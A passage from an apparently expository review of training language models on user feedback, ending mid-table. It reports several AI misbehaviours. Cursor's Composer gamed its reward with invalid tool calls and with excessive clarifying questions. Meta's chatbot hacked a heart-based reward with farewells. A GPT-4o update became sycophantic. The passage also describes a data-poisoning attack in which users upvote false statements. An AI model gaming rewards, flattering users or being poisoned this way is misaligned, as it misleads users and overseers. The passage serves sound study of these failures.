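The researchers then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. When the reward model ranked answers that Llama had written before training began, Llama's average score on six tests rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When it ranked new answers written during training, the average rose to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model used in the same way. Using new answers mattered at least as much as the source of the judgements, which supports using on-policy data. The prompts came from a general instruction dataset, so the gain did not come from training on users' requests.

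A small number of bad labels had a large effect. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected the labels for 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. But its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the corrections also seem to have made it favor refusals too often.

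Neither a revised answer nor a reward model is necessary in the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. It relies on the fact that a model can often see its mistake once it has read the user's reply. The developer runs the model twice over the answer it gave, once with only the original conversation and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token, the training signal is

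log P(token, given the reply) − log P(token, without it).

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes and adds a sentence. The user complains that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the model gave the comma after "yes" a probability of 0.60 before reading the complaint and 0.05 after. The signal is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes the comma less likely. The probability of "yes" stays high and hardly changes. If the user had replied with an unrelated request, such as 27 times 4, the signal would be near zero for every token.

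The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five tests. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following exact instructions. When it was trained on randomly drawn conversations instead, the gains were smaller and its score on difficult prompts fell slightly. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult prompts. Training models to imitate the logged answers worked far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because many of those answers came from older models.

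This method doesn't check whether a reply applies to other people. That is a drawback when one model serves everyone, but not when a model adapts to a single user. In a simulation with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 95% of comparisons after 200 interactions. It also adjusted when the researchers reversed the user's tastes. But the same language model played the user and judged the answers, so real people would probably be harder to please.

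Programmers often correct a model by editing its code without comment. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion tool at the Chinese company Tencent that learns from these edits. When the tool suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished working there, it takes whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. Another language model trims this to a sensible length for a suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal details. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the completion model to suggest the programmer's final version.

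Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than Tencent's house style. The model also wrote a larger share of all code, up from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that its acceptance rate didn't rise just because it limited itself to safe suggestions.

These are before-and-after figures, and the team kept changing how it selected and cleaned the data during those months. Dong and colleagues don't report a control trained on an equal amount of newly collected ordinary code, so the contribution of users' edits is unclear. Data was plentiful, with more than 10,000 daily users sending an average of 273 requests each. A single day's traffic therefore contained over 50 times as many requests as the 50,000 examples in the main training set. Code suits this approach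 unusually well because programmers need the result to work and will usually fix it if it doesn't, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final version may be a quick workaround.

### When repeated learning decays

Most of these experiments train a model once on a fixed set of logs. In a loop, the trained model produces the next logs, so a mistake in choosing examples can compound. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this by giving very small models a simulated job. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 purchases in an online shop for a simulated user. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

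When the model's work was judged by the true outcome, its score on separate test purchases rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work and could see the user's reaction, the average score across five year-long runs reached 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and was 5 at the end of the year.

Kongsilp then used a separate model, fixed during each run, to judge success from users' reactions. This worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly, but less well with users who behaved more like people. Some of them thanked the model warmly for trying and left without buying anything, which the judge counted as a success. Three of five runs collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night, having trained on one to three such failures.

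An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and departures for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous judge. With the improved judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but there were only about two a day, and Kongsilp could not establish whether this scarcity caused the decline.

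Even when users' reactions are read accurately, they can mislead if users don't know whether the model succeeded. In a simulated customer-service job, customers could not see the company's database, and they sincerely thanked the model for bookings it had got wrong. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true successes also lowered its overall score, to 13%. Nearly three quarters of those successes came from one of the two kinds of task it practised. Kongsilp suggests that such unbalanced training data may narrow a model's skills, though the experiment did not test this.

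These figures can't safely be applied directly to a large assistant. The users were simulated, the models were tiny, and most of what the models learned in the shop was to complete a purchase at all. A single polite goodbye could dominate a night's training because there were so few other examples, whereas a product with millions of users would average over many. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that users share. People who ask for legal or medical advice often can't tell whether it is right, so they may give thanks for wrong advice, and a larger sample of their thanks would contain the same error.

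### Hostile feedback

In the best-known case of users manipulating a chatbot, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of those posts only repeated text that users had dictated, so Tay is weaker evidence about the dangers of training on user data than its fame suggests.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on training by an ordinary user, who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot edit the answers or the training data. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement and sometimes a true one, then gives the false one a thumbs-up. When the developer later trains on the ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask ordinary questions.

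The researchers simulated this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them from the attacker. They trained it with KTO, which uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs of answers. After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the attack's effects.

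Results on open-ended questions were more mixed. The model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to relevant programming tasks. But it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news unless the attacker supplied far more data. When half of 10,000 examples were hostile, it repeated them in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing careless code, than to make it believe something new. The coding result is more worrying because the flawed code works and a hurried programmer may not notice the problem.

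In these experiments, an attacker could influence the model even when honest users supplied far more examples. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This is probably because the hostile examples all favored the false claim, while the honest ratings concerned thousands of other subjects and had little bearing on it.

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defence designed to stop the attack. When they repeated the attack with DPO, it was much weaker, and the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. They count this as evidence that the vulnerability is general, but it also suggests that the training method makes a considerable difference. Limiting how much data each user can contribute would help only if the limit were strict. OpenAI's limit for InstructGPT was 200 prompts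 per user, twice the number of hostile examples in the dilution test, and an attacker can open several accounts.

The filters in the other experiments might catch some attacks, but the researchers tested them on ordinary noise. A reward model like the one Jin and colleagues used would probably reject an obvious falsehood, but it cannot check whether a plausible headline about yesterday's stock market is true. Kleine Buening and colleagues say their method cannot tell harmless replies from hostile ones. They suggest adding principles to the hint given to the model, but did not try this. A developer can avoid this particular attack by taking only prompts from users and having labellers judge the answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but then it also loses what honest users say about their own requests.

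## Live product tests of training on user reactions

Most of the experiments on replies and ratings used a language model to judge the results, and some used one to play the user. A company with a product can instead train on its users' reactions, give the new model to some of them, and measure what they do. Companies have described four such cases in enough detail to assess: two coding tools from Cursor, Meta's chatbot, and an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days. In three of the four, training also produced behaviour that the developer didn't want.

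### Code suggestions and when to show none

Cursor Tab is the autocomplete system in the Cursor code editor. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next change and, if it is confident enough, shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, Cursor, September 2025) reports that the system handles over 400 million requests a day. Each acceptance or rejection gives the company implicit feedback.

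Cursor wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions. Sometimes the code doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next, and then even a perfect model should show nothing. One solution is a separate filter, like the one GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had in 2022. It scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to teach its Tab model when to show no suggestion.

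Jackson and his co-authors explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

With a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 20% chance earns −0.05, which is worse than showing nothing. The threshold is 25%, and a developer could set a different threshold, t, by making the reward 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The model doesn't have to output an estimate of the chance of acceptance, because training favours showing suggestions whose average reward is positive.

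Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the option to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there. Accounting for size seems necessary, because a model could otherwise score well by offering only closing brackets and other trivial completions that nearly everyone accepts.

The frequent releases follow from the mathematics of the training method, which is called a policy gradient. To raise the average reward J, the developer adjusts the model in the direction

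∇J = E[r × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and r is the reward. Training makes an action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. E is an average over the actions of the model being trained. Once an update changes the model, the logged suggestions come from the previous version, so averaging over them no longer gives the right direction for the next update.

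Suppose that in a common situation the old model offered completion A 90% of the time and completion B 10% of the time, and that after several updates the model offers A 20% of the time and B 80%. Of 1,000 suggestions logged from the old model, 900 are for A, which the model now rarely offers. The developer could reweight the logs, as with a mismatched set of training prompts, counting each A as 0.22 and each B as 8. But by the same formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 old suggestions would be about as informative as 155 fresh ones. The logs would also contain nothing about a completion that only the new model offers.

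Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and starts collecting data again. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If the process ran around the clock, users would get 12 to 16 versions a day, whereas most developers release a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If traffic was comparable, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This is an improvement for people who dislike interruptions, but they get about the same amount of help.

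An ideal filter, removing 21 of every 100 suggestions and only ones nobody would have accepted, would raise the acceptance rate by 27%, almost exactly the reported increase. The figures are therefore no evidence that the suggestions themselves got better, though they don't rule it out. Jackson and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be the old model with a filter like Copilot's, or say whether the figures come from an A/B test.

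### A coding agent retrained every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer takes a request in plain language, then reads files, runs commands and edits the project's code. Acceptance is a weak sign of good code, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so Cursor also looks at what happens afterwards.

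Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating the programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, who oversees the agent and redirects it. Training on live use removes the need to simulate the programmer.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts them into rewards. It updates the model, then runs tests to check that nothing important has got worse. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data is on-policy, but the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

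Some of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each task. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, explains that a model in a simulation can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. If most attempts succeed, the developer knows that the task was feasible and that the failed attempts were poor. A user's request gets only one attempt, so a complaint may mean that the model did badly or only that the task was hard.

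Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, calls live training "pretty inefficient" in the same interview, because expensive processors stand idle while the company waits for data. He also says it can't produce a good model from scratch, since nobody would use a bad one long enough to supply feedback. Cursor therefore trains the model offline until it is worth using, then improves it on live data, a step Dzhulgakov calls the "cherry on top".

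Cursor tested training on user reactions with Composer 1.5, in an A/B test among people using Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a rate of 10 dissatisfied follow-ups per 100 requests would fall to about 9.7.

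Jackson and colleagues give no starting levels, numbers of users or margins of error, so readers cannot tell how precise these gains are. The shorter delay also makes the gains harder to interpret, because people may complain less when they wait less. Cursor was also probably measuring something close to what it had trained for, since the rewards came from the same kinds of reaction. The test shows that the training moved those reactions in the intended direction, but it is harder to tell whether programmers ended up with better software.

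Training on simulated tasks has produced larger gains, although the measures are not comparable. Cursor trained Composer 2 by further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the model's accuracy on CursorBench as 61.3%, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5.

Live training also led Composer to exploit two gaps in the reward. The first involved tool calls, the structured instructions an agent uses to open a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

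The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken tool call in effect scores 0. Cursor deliberately designed Tab's reward so that doing nothing scored 0, but it gave Composer the same option by accident. Broken calls could become more common without earning a reward, because training makes penalised attempts less likely and shifts their probability to other outputs, including the one kind of failure that carried no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as bad outcomes.

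The second gap was harder to close. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could not be penalised for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, because requests can be ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that it never stopped favouring further questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. The company noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. Too strong a correction would lead the model to make unnecessary edits, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a separate test of whether it leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question.

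Jackson and colleagues accept that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the hacks are more likely to be caught. A model that cheats on a benchmark simply gets a higher score, whereas users trying to get work done will object, so each hack amounts to a bug report. This is true of some hacks, but the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both hacks arose where the reward failed to do that. Cursor noticed the fall in editing because it was tracking the right statistic, and by then users had presumably answered many needless questions.

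Developers can also catch cheating in simulations, before it affects users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format, and recovered the signature of a deleted function. Cursor's monitoring tools detected this.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, also learned from written hints, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues' models learned from users' replies. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a list of the available tools at that point and trains the model to respond as though it had seen the list. Cursor creates the hints itself, so the method doesn't depend on a user noticing the error.

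Cursor then used its logs on a much larger scale to train Grok 4.5, a model it developed jointly with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of programmers working with agents. These logs were bulk training material, whereas the five-hour cycle used logs to judge the latest version. An old copy of Cursor's own code also got into the training data by accident, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench. The five-hour cycle relies on CursorBench to stop bad versions, so a similar leak could make that check less reliable. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

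Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen its five-hour cycle again as agents take on longer tasks. Users currently react within about an hour of an edit, but agents may soon return to the user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this to make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta ran the best-controlled of these tests. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions, and randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of them. Differences between the versions therefore show the effect of training on these reactions, which Cursor's published figures can't isolate.

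A user leaves a heart by pressing and holding a message and choosing the emoji. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose hearts because Meta gets enough traffic to collect plenty of them despite the low rate, because their meaning is clear, and because people who give them tend to come back. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds.

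This is weak evidence that hearts indicate lasting satisfaction. People who already enjoy talking to chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate. The largest increase in the experiment was 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to return and the relationship held at that scale, an increase of that size would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

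To predict hearts, the researchers trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on a million responses, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They oversampled hearted responses so that they made up a tenth of the data. The model estimates P, the probability of a heart, and its loss is

−log P for a response with a heart, and −log(1 − P) for one without.

If the predicted probability of a heart, P, is 0.2, the loss is 1.61 when there was a heart and 0.22 when there wasn't. Most reward models learn from two answers to the same prompt, but here each prompt has only one, so the model has to learn how much the answer contributed to the reaction. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only one answer from each pair in a public set of preference comparisons. Accuracy at choosing the better answer fell by only 3%. But a missing heart is a much vaguer label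 than a rejected answer, because 999 users in 1,000 leave no heart whether or not they liked the response.

Given one new response with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

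The model predicted the reactions of whole groups of users very well. Han and colleagues compared the average score it gave each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. With only ten versions, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would let Meta reject a bad candidate before any user saw it. However, Meta hadn't trained any of these versions directly for hearts, so the correlation might not hold for a chatbot trained to maximise the score.

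The researchers then used the score to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. Helpfulness, safety and hearts each had their own reward model and prompts. The researchers kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight for hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
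|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. Han and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for the rise in hearts of about 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, whereas Meta assigned users rather than prompts to versions, and one user can leave dozens of hearts. The aggressive version's gain is almost certainly not due to chance, but the moderate version's easily could be.

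Detecting changes in signals this rare takes a lot of traffic. A developer needs about 1.6 million messages per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative rise from a base rate of 0.1%. Detecting a 2% relative rise, which is closer to the gains Cursor reports, would take about 39 million per version.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because this kind of reward has no natural zero, but the differences between scores can be interpreted. A gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56%. The loss per answer is small, but it affects ordinary requests of every kind, and users gave the aggressive version only 280 more hearts per million messages. Safety violations, measured on prompts designed to provoke them, rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

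The most visible side effect was that the chatbot kept saying goodbye, with phrases like "bye, sending love!". People often leave a heart on the last message of a conversation that went well, so in the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The pleasant conversation presumably led to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only the correlation. Reinforcement learning then made the chatbot say goodbye more often. In one example, it answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. In another, the user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

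The moderate version seems to have hacked its reward too, though less than the aggressive version did. Compared with the baseline, the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues see reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because only that one repeated its farewells over and over.

The farewells can't explain most of the gain in hearts. If responses with "bye" kept their twofold advantage, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts, which rose by 28%. The rest probably came from tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about as long as before. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Whether the extra cheerfulness is an improvement or a less obvious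 form of the same hack depends on what users wanted, which the number of hearts doesn't measure. Han and colleagues concluded that their reward model was probably useful only for tone and style.

The paper suggests rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. This should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation and penalise one at the beginning, but the paper leaves the idea to future work.

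### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

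The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined many rewards in reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

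An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks the model about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the thumbs score has weight w, the totals are

candid: 1.0 + 0.2w; flattering: 0.7 + 0.8w.

The flattering answer wins when w is above 0.5. Suppose two separate changes to the training each raise w by 0.3. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins, by 1.06 to 0.94, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 1.18 to 1.12. The combination would fail even though each change would pass its own test. OpenAI's account has the same pattern. The company tested changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of the data separately, and each looked beneficial.

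It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and neither of its two reports describes retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. The first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback in general. The second adds that users' saved memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

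Before the release, OpenAI had run its standard tests and an A/B test on a small number of users, and both looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody reported sycophancy as such. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and decided to release the model.

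The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the fault because it used much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model learns to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people, the extra thumbs-ups will look like success. Users also see only their own conversations, so someone whose business plan gets warm praise can't tell that the model praises everyone's plans. The testers could compare the new and old versions across many subjects, which may be why they noticed a difference.

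OpenAI says it was wrong to release the model, and in hindsight it plainly was. But the decision was less foolish at the time than it now looks, because testers probably have some reservations about the tone of many updates that turn out fine, and a company that held back every such update would release very little. OpenAI's greater failure was that it had discussed sycophancy but never built a test for it, which could have measured what made the testers uneasy.

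By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This complicates OpenAI's argument for gradual release. Real use exposed a fault that the company's own tests had missed, and it could reverse the update. But the earlier, smaller release, the A/B test, had encouraged OpenAI to go ahead.

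OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction but did not say how it would measure that. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, which it considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

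### The limits of A/B tests

Random assignment makes two groups of users alike except for chance and the version they receive. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the version is the cause. This makes a randomized test much better evidence of cause than before-and-after figures, such as Tencent's for its code-completion tool. Meta's test leaves little doubt that training a chatbot to earn hearts increases the number it receives.

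A live test can't show that the extra heart reactions did users any good. A bug in a code edit can go unnoticed for months, and a user may give a thumbs-up to advice to quit a job, then regret following it a year later. Counting returning users doesn't solve the problem, since people may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. Long-term outcomes are also harder to train on. Han and colleagues warn that a reward model may predict retention much less accurately than it predicts heart reactions, because retention depends so little on any particular response.

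A longer test would help, but when retraining replaces a version after five hours, nobody can measure that version's effects over six months. A developer could instead keep a random group of users on models that never learn from live reactions, and after six months compare their work, or their opinion of the advice they received, with everyone else's. This would test the whole loop rather than one version of the model. None of the four accounts describes such a test.

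An easier safeguard is to judge a model on something other than the signal it was trained to improve. Meta measured helpfulness and safety separately from hearts, so Han and colleagues could report what got worse as hearts increased. OpenAI had no separate measure of sycophancy, so the only warning came from its testers.

Nobody outside these companies has replicated the results, which would be hard without the same product, logs and users. The accounts also differ in how much a reader can check. Han and colleagues publish their weights, sample sizes and statistical formulas. Cursor gives percentages without sample sizes, in posts that also promote its product. OpenAI gives no measurements of how sycophantic the model became or how well it did in the A/B test. The failures are easier to believe than the gains, because companies have little reason to invent failures and three companies with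 different products reported similar ones.

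## Theory and simulations of repeated release and retraining

Live tests cover one update or a few weeks of updates. A developer that releases and retrains for years repeats the loop many more times, and effects too small to notice in one round can accumulate. The evidence on long runs comes from mathematics and from experiments that retrain small models on the models' own outputs, often with a program in place of the users.

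### Keeping an answer as a form of reward

In the simplest loop, the developer collects the answers that users keep, such as code suggestions they accept or answers they post online, discards the rest, and fine-tunes the next model to imitate the kept ones. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that this is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one.

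The proof is short. Reinforcement learning of the kind Cursor uses moves the model in the direction E[r × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)], where r is the reward and π is the probability the model gives the answer. Suppose the model writes N answers and users keep N₊ of them. With rewards of 1 and 0, the discarded answers drop out of the average, which leaves

(1/N) Σ ∇ log π(answer | prompt), summed over the kept answers.

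Supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers minimises the loss

L = −(1/N₊) Σ log π(answer | prompt), summed over the same answers.

A step that reduces this loss goes in the direction −∇L = (1/N₊) Σ ∇ log π(answer | prompt). The reinforcement learning step goes in the same direction but is N₊/N times as long. If users keep 300 answers out of 1,000, for example, it is 0.3 times as long. The developer can remove this difference by changing the learning rate.

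The match is exact only when the answers come from the model being trained. Corrêa and colleagues show that when the kept answers come from an earlier version, fine-tuning acts as if each one carried an extra weight equal to the old model's probability of giving it divided by the current model's. An answer that the old version gave 40% of the time and the current one gives 10% of the time counts four times as much, so training on old logs pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

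A developer can therefore be running reinforcement learning without having chosen a reward. Users may keep an answer because it is correct, because it is short, or because it agrees with them, and training reinforces all of these. Corrêa and colleagues worry that such a reward could work against safety training without this being visible in the developer's code. They also point out that the loop can run without access to logs, because people post the outputs they like and the next developer to collect text from the web trains on them.

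### How a small preference takes over

Suppose a model answers in two styles, each half the time, and users keep 60% of the answers in the first style and 30% of those in the second. Out of 100 answers, they keep 30 of the first and 15 of the second. If the next model reproduces this mix, it uses the first style 67% of the time. Each further round doubles the odds, from 2:1 to 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1, which raises the first style's share to 80%, 89% and 94%.

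The developer's measure improves, from users keeping 45% of answers at the start to a predicted 58% after four rounds. But suppose the figures reflect two groups of users, 60% who keep only answers in the first style and 30% who keep only answers in the second. The smaller group used to get an answer it liked half the time and now gets one 6% of the time, although nobody's tastes have changed.

A weaker preference has the same effect more slowly. If users keep 51% of one style and 49% of the other, the odds take about 17 rounds to double. With a release every three months, that is more than four years. With a release every five hours, it could be under four days, but only if each update were large enough for the model to fully match the mix of styles users kept. A single small training step is not that large.

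Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove the general result. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows a user four pictures and lets the user pick one to enlarge. In their model, users choose among K outputs, with the chance of choosing output x proportional to e^r(x), where r measures how much they like it. When K is large, one round of retraining on the chosen outputs gives

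new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's outputs).

After many rounds, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of e^r among the model's outputs, where r is the reward, so improvement slows as the outputs become more alike. Ferbach and colleagues also show that t rounds have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t for drifting from the starting model.

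Mixing in data from outside the loop limits the drift. The table continues the two-style example, but part of every training set is now fixed data in which both styles are equally common.

| Fixed data in each training set | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 65% | 76% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
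| 50% | 50% | 58% | 62% | 63% | 64% | 64% |

Even 10% real data keeps the second style from disappearing, but real data helps much less against sabotage. In the 2025 paper *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, an image generator retrained on what simulated users liked drew more and more aeroplanes, their favourite subject. The paper found that when some of the choices were malicious, a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

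### Planning puzzles over five generations

Corrêa and colleagues also tested the loop on Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They gave it 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, scheduling rovers on Mars, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. A program checked each plan. They fine-tuned the next generation on the correct plans found so far, keeping only the shortest for each task, and repeated this five times. They trained a separate series of models for each domain.

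| Domain | Tasks solved by the original model | Tasks solved by generation 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 196% |
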